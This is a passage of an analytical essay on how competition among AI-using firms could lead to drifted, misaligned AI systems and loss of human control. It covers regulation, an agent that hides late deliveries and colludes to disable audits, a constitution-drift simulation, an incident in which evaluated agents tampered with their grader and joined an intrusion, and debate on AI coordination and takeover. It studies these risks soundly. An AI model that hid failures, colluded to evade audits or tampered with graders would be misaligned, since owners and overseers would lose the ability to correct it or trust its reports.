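These rules barely address how much owners may let their AI systems do alone. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must explain how they assess and reduce such risks, including those from models they use internally, but they don't have to keep a person in charge of any particular decision. The White House accord comes closest to a direct restriction, saying that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. That provision covers actions nobody authorised, so it would not apply to Norland, where the founder authorised every order.

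Norland would also fall outside all three state laws, because it buys AI rather than developing it. A rule that addressed its problem would apply to users of AI. It might require every pump maker to have a person approve any new supplier, or make each company liable for the water its suppliers take. Governments already write such rules for particular trades, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a loose example. A general law would be much harder to write, because a check that prevents disasters in one business can cause pointless delays in another.

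*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover most of the powers that Shulman thought would have to bargain. However, G20 declarations have no legal force, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact would limit the pressure only if governments turned "human control" into duties they could check, such as never leaving certain listed military and commercial decisions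 to a machine.

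## Whether competition among aligned AIs turns into competition among misaligned ones

Laws and treaties bind the people who own AI systems, so they limit competition only while those people control the systems. Owners could lose that control gradually. The world would then move from competing aligned AIs to uncoordinated misaligned AIs, and then to coordinating misaligned AIs, and a treaty written for obedient systems might be useless by the time anyone needed it.

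### How an obedient system could stop being one

Norland's purchasing agent might go through the following changes.

| What happens | Is the agent trying to do what Norland wants? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The founder lets the agent order without a signature | Yes | Norland's agent and its rivals' agents drain an aquifer |
| The software firm retrains the agent on savings | Less and less | The agent starts to hide late deliveries |
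| The agent pursues good savings figures for their own sake | No | It makes deals that the founder would forbid |
| Agents at several companies help one another evade checks | No | Owners can't find or correct the problem |

Strictly speaking, the agent stops being intent-aligned once it tries to report savings whether or not Norland gains from them. Before that, the outcome is bad but the agent is still intent-aligned.

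Davidson is right that wider discretion isn't a failure in itself, but it can remove the information that keeps a system aligned. Suppose the agent used to propose 10,000 orders a year and the manager rejected 2 per cent of them. Those rejections gave the software firm 200 new examples a year of savings that Norland didn't want. If the manager no longer signs off on orders, the firm has only the savings figures to train on.

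Norland could avoid this with fairly little effort by having the founder judge a few hundred orders a year after the agent has placed them, which wouldn't delay anything. So the change from obedience to score-chasing isn't inevitable, but somebody has to keep doing the reviews. In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith mentions a corresponding disadvantage for those who try to keep their successors' values from drifting, since competitors who don't care about drift can save the resources this takes.

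El and Zou found that training models to win over an audience usually made them more misaligned. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) followed a population of AI agents through 100 rounds of competition. A language model ran 100 farms that grew hops or barley and had to trade with one another to make beer. Each farm had a short written constitution, which at first required the farm to return at least half its beer to humans. The farm could invest the rest in expansion. Each round, 40 farms closed and new ones replaced them. The farms that invested most were the most likely to win the new ones, which inherited their constitutions. The model also revised every constitution based on the farm's results.

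The instructions for these revisions were to keep existing principles, but humans received only 14 per cent of the beer over the whole run and about 6 per cent in the last 20 rounds. Many constitutions still mentioned humans at the end, but the commitment had weakened, become conditional or been replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. A farm could follow its current constitution faithfully and still do something the original designers would have rejected.

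Chassang built some of this drift into the simulation. In each round, the program chose about a quarter of the farms at random and had the model rewrite one of each farm's ten possible principles from scratch. If it chose evenly among the ten, a given principle had a 2.5 per cent chance of disappearing each round. Even if selfish farms had no advantage, only about 8 per cent of principles would last 100 rounds, unless the model happened to write them back in. Chassang used high rates of change to make the simulation cheaper, so it doesn't show how fast real systems would drift.

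Competition also affected the result, because aligned farms did better when they could exclude selfish ones. When the starting constitution included a rule that farms should reject partners who hadn't committed to returning at least 40 per cent, humans received 22 per cent of the beer. A further rule against trading with unselective farms raised their share to 27 per cent, but so many trades failed that the amount of beer they received hardly increased.

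Exclusion works only while the farms that practise it are common. Suppose strict farms return half their beer to humans and trade only with one another, so selfish farms can trade only among themselves. When a third of all farms are selfish, a strict farm finds a willing partner two times in three and invests half its beer. A selfish farm finds one only one time in three but invests all its beer, so the two grow equally fast. Once selfish farms exceed a third, they take over. Chassang got better results from "pragmatic" farms, which share with humans and exclude others only while they have a large enough majority. Pragmatic farms kept alignment higher for longer, but they are designed to give humans nothing when they lack that majority.

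Selection on success can also preserve some good conduct. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that can either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time and observing the rule the other 20 per cent. If every copy in a lineage always chooses the task, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards observing the rule. A lineage survives if one copy in five observes the rule, although an average copy then earns a reward only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). As in Lo and Zhao's model, good conduct works as insurance. But most copies still break the rule, even if their owner wants it kept.

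The goals a drifted system would end up with are harder to predict. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that human values came from harsh evolutionary competition, so competition can't strip all values away. This is a good reason to doubt that only growth without values would survive. It is less comforting for people, because the values that evolved in humans mostly concern other humans, and AI systems might likewise come to care mostly about one another.

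### Bob's business

The world can become misaligned without any system's goals changing. *Misalignment and misuse* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes hypothetical AI systems that plan business strategy. They make companies more profitable, but in the long run they gather resources and influence, and their only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. Bob is deciding whether to get one, which would make his business thrive instead of struggle. He suspects that AI systems will control everything within several hundred years if this continues, but he probably gets one anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a catastrophe.

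Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses. Grace asks whether this is misuse (people wanted the bad outcome), misalignment (the AI wanted it) or an accident. She answers that the technology created an option, "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future", that suited both Bob and the AI but was worse for everyone else. Choosing it required both a Bob willing to misuse AI and a misaligned AI.

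Removing either one supports Grace's answer. An aligned strategist would also make Bob rich, but it would hand over the proceeds when he asked, so he and his heirs could still decide how to use them. And if Bob and other owners cared enough about the distant future, they wouldn't buy the misaligned system. If only Bob refused, though, it would make little difference, because a competitor could buy the system and take his customers.

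During Bob's lifetime, the strategist gives him what he asks for, and an auditor would probably see only aligned AIs competing for business. Several centuries later, the same systems control nearly everything. Their goals may never have changed, so comparing each new version of the strategist with the previous one might not reveal the danger. The auditor would have to know what the strategist would do once it no longer needed Bob.

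### Whether drifted systems would act together

AI systems with goals of their own might fight one another instead of joining forces against people. For example, an agent whose goal is high savings figures at Norland competes for the same cheap foundries as an agent with the same goal at a rival company.

Wei Dai has long argued that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) pointed out that two companies that want to cooperate can either trade or merge. Trading involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, while merging makes it harder to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interests. Merging might be much more attractive to AIs. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he suggested that they could combine their goals and become a single agent.

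Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied the idea to whole economies. Companies stop growing partly because employees want different things and hide information from one another. Copies of one AI would have the same values, so they could ask each other for the truth. Suppose a foundry can make a casting for 60 and Norland would pay up to 90. Norland won't reveal that figure, because the foundry would then charge it. If the foundry guesses too high and asks for 100, there is no sale, and the two companies together miss out on a gain of 30. If copies of one AI ran both companies, they would share the figure and the foundry would make the casting.

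Rohin Shah found this argument compelling for human-level AI aligned with one person, but thought some difficulties would remain, since a large company's plan can be too complicated to explain even to staff who want it to succeed. Shah also doubted that economic competition would force countries to put everything under one AI, because an inefficient country doesn't disappear. Dai answered that such a country would still lose influence over the future, and that military rivalry would add to the pressure.

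Dai argues that systems with uniform values have the advantage. Such systems needn't be misaligned, and his example is a company whose AIs all serve its chief executive. He did give one reason safety might be a handicap. An AI that people can switch off or change probably couldn't merge with one they can't, presumably because people could later undo the bargain.

Critch used Dai's point to explain how the Production Web could overwhelm the societies that built it. In his account, the parts of each culture that handle production share a simple aim, so they cooperate with each other better than the cultures as a whole do.

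Christiano asked for a concrete case and suggested one in which the United States and China both have productive widget industries. An American firm that freely gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would remove it. To benefit the United States, the American industry should also sell the methods for as much as possible. Christiano therefore saw no reason why widget makers should cooperate across borders more readily than their countries do. For the same reason, he expected monopolies in the Production Web to charge one another whatever earned them most. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained.

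Christiano's objection succeeds against Critch's general claim. Companies run by aligned AI could make the same bargain, so Critch's reply doesn't show that the production systems have any special advantage. Two systems that each want their own company to produce the most have similar goals, but they are rivals. They would be partners only if each wanted total production to rise regardless of which company produced more.

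Rivals can still share an obstacle. The agents at twenty pump makers might compete for every casting and still all benefit if an auditor stopped checking their delivery records. They could help disable the audit without revealing any trade secrets. Competing human firms similarly lobby together against a regulation, although each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

An incident in 2026 suggests that large groups of agents can act together in this way. During an evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated computing environment. Lo and Zhao report that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and that about 700 took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Chassang thinks it plausible that deviant agents used message boards and visible successes to win others over, but as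 *Alignment by Socialization* notes, the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. All the agents were in one company's evaluation, so the incident doesn't support the claim that competition among owners leads to joint action.

Shulman saw a substantial possibility that a robot rebellion would include software from more than one company or country. With only a few leading AI companies, a failure in one company's software could spread to many users.

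People could lose control even if the systems never cooperated. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Grace argues that if powerful AI agents have their own agendas, those agents will get their way, perhaps in one crushing step or "in a trillion small familiar ways". Cooperation matters more for whether people can regain control, because they might be able to use one drifted system to expose another, but not if the two were working together. This is one reason to agree with *The Polarity Problem*, which suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity.

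The remedies also change as systems drift. Carlsmith distinguishes competition that every party would prefer to stop, such as an arms race, from competition with a rival that wants only growth. An agreement can end the first kind but not the second, because the rival would accept nothing in exchange for growing less. Competition between owners is mostly of the first kind. A drifted system that wants something specific might still bargain, as a paperclip maximiser would if fighting wasted metal, but people would need something to bargain with.

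### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If alignment can lapse, starting with aligned systems isn't enough. Suppose the world begins with competing aligned AIs and has a 3 per cent chance each year of passing into one of the misaligned cases. The chance that this happens within 20 years is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46,

or about 46 per cent. The 3 per cent is invented, and the sum assumes that the risk is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that nobody ever corrects a lapse. All three assumptions are questionable.

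The yearly risk would probably fall if aligned systems helped researchers align their successors. If it started at 3 per cent and fell by a fifth each year, the total risk over 20 years would be about 14 per cent. But the yearly risk could also rise as owners reviewed less of what their systems did. If it grew by a tenth each year from the same starting point, the total risk over 20 years would be about 84 per cent.

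The years may not be independent either, because whatever makes alignment durable in one year probably does so in the next. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be durable, with no yearly risk, or fragile, with a risk of 6 per cent a year. The risk in the first year is still 3 per cent, but the total over 20 years is about 35 per cent. Each safe year would also be modest evidence that alignment is durable.

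Whether people can correct lapses makes the biggest difference. If they had a 50 per cent chance each year of reversing a lapse, the chance of being in a misaligned case after 20 years would be only about 6 per cent, although the chance of at least one lapse would still be 46 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people could still retrain or replace systems that had drifted. This would be harder if people relied on the systems or if the systems cooperated with one another.

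### Objections to treating the cases as one process

Treating the three cases as stages makes it easy to count the same catastrophe twice. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which competition among aligned AIs plays an essential part, and a 12 per cent chance of one in which misaligned AIs do. If 7 percentage points of each figure come from the same histories, in which competition produced the misaligned systems, the total risk is 15 per cent, not 22. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes its families of bad AI scenarios, which include loss of control and concentration of power, as "non-mutually-exclusive", so their probabilities can't simply be added either. To estimate the total risk, a forecaster should count each history once. Someone choosing between remedies can reasonably count a history under every remedy that would have prevented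 it. Grace's story, for example, would count under both better alignment and rules on what Bob may buy.

Another objection is that an outcome isn't misaligned if some people still want it. Shah thought Dai's argument should mainly make people worry about stable authoritarian regimes, in which a government gains power through AI and citizens can no longer control the government. If the AI systems do what the rulers want, they are intent-aligned, and calling them misaligned would shift the blame from the rulers to the machines. Their combined activity could still count as effective misalignment, because that term concerns human interests in general. But whether it does depends on whose interests matter, which no test of the systems could settle.

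We can test, at least in principle, whether the owners could still change course. If Bob's AI strategist would sell the business and restore a river when he told it to, then Bob is responsible for what it does when he doesn't give that order. The system is misaligned if it would refuse or only pretend to comply, even if Bob is delighted with his profits and never gives the order.

Christiano and Kosoy would object that the whole passage only describes failed alignment, which is the same problem whether competition or carelessness caused it. They are right that alignment has failed, and a method that kept systems permanently aligned at no expense would prevent the drift. It would also prevent Grace's outcome, because Bob could buy an equally profitable strategist that was aligned with him.

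But competition may explain why a known method stops working. If alignment needs regular upkeep, such as the founder's yearly review of orders, an owner can have a good method and still stop paying for the upkeep. More research would help by making the upkeep cheaper, and a rule requiring every pump maker to do the reviews would help even if they stayed expensive. Shulman accepted part of this account. He thought competitive pressure was the main reason owners would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He also thought reasonably effective alignment between each system and its owner would eliminate most of the risk, but that would be true only if owners maintained the alignment through years of retraining.
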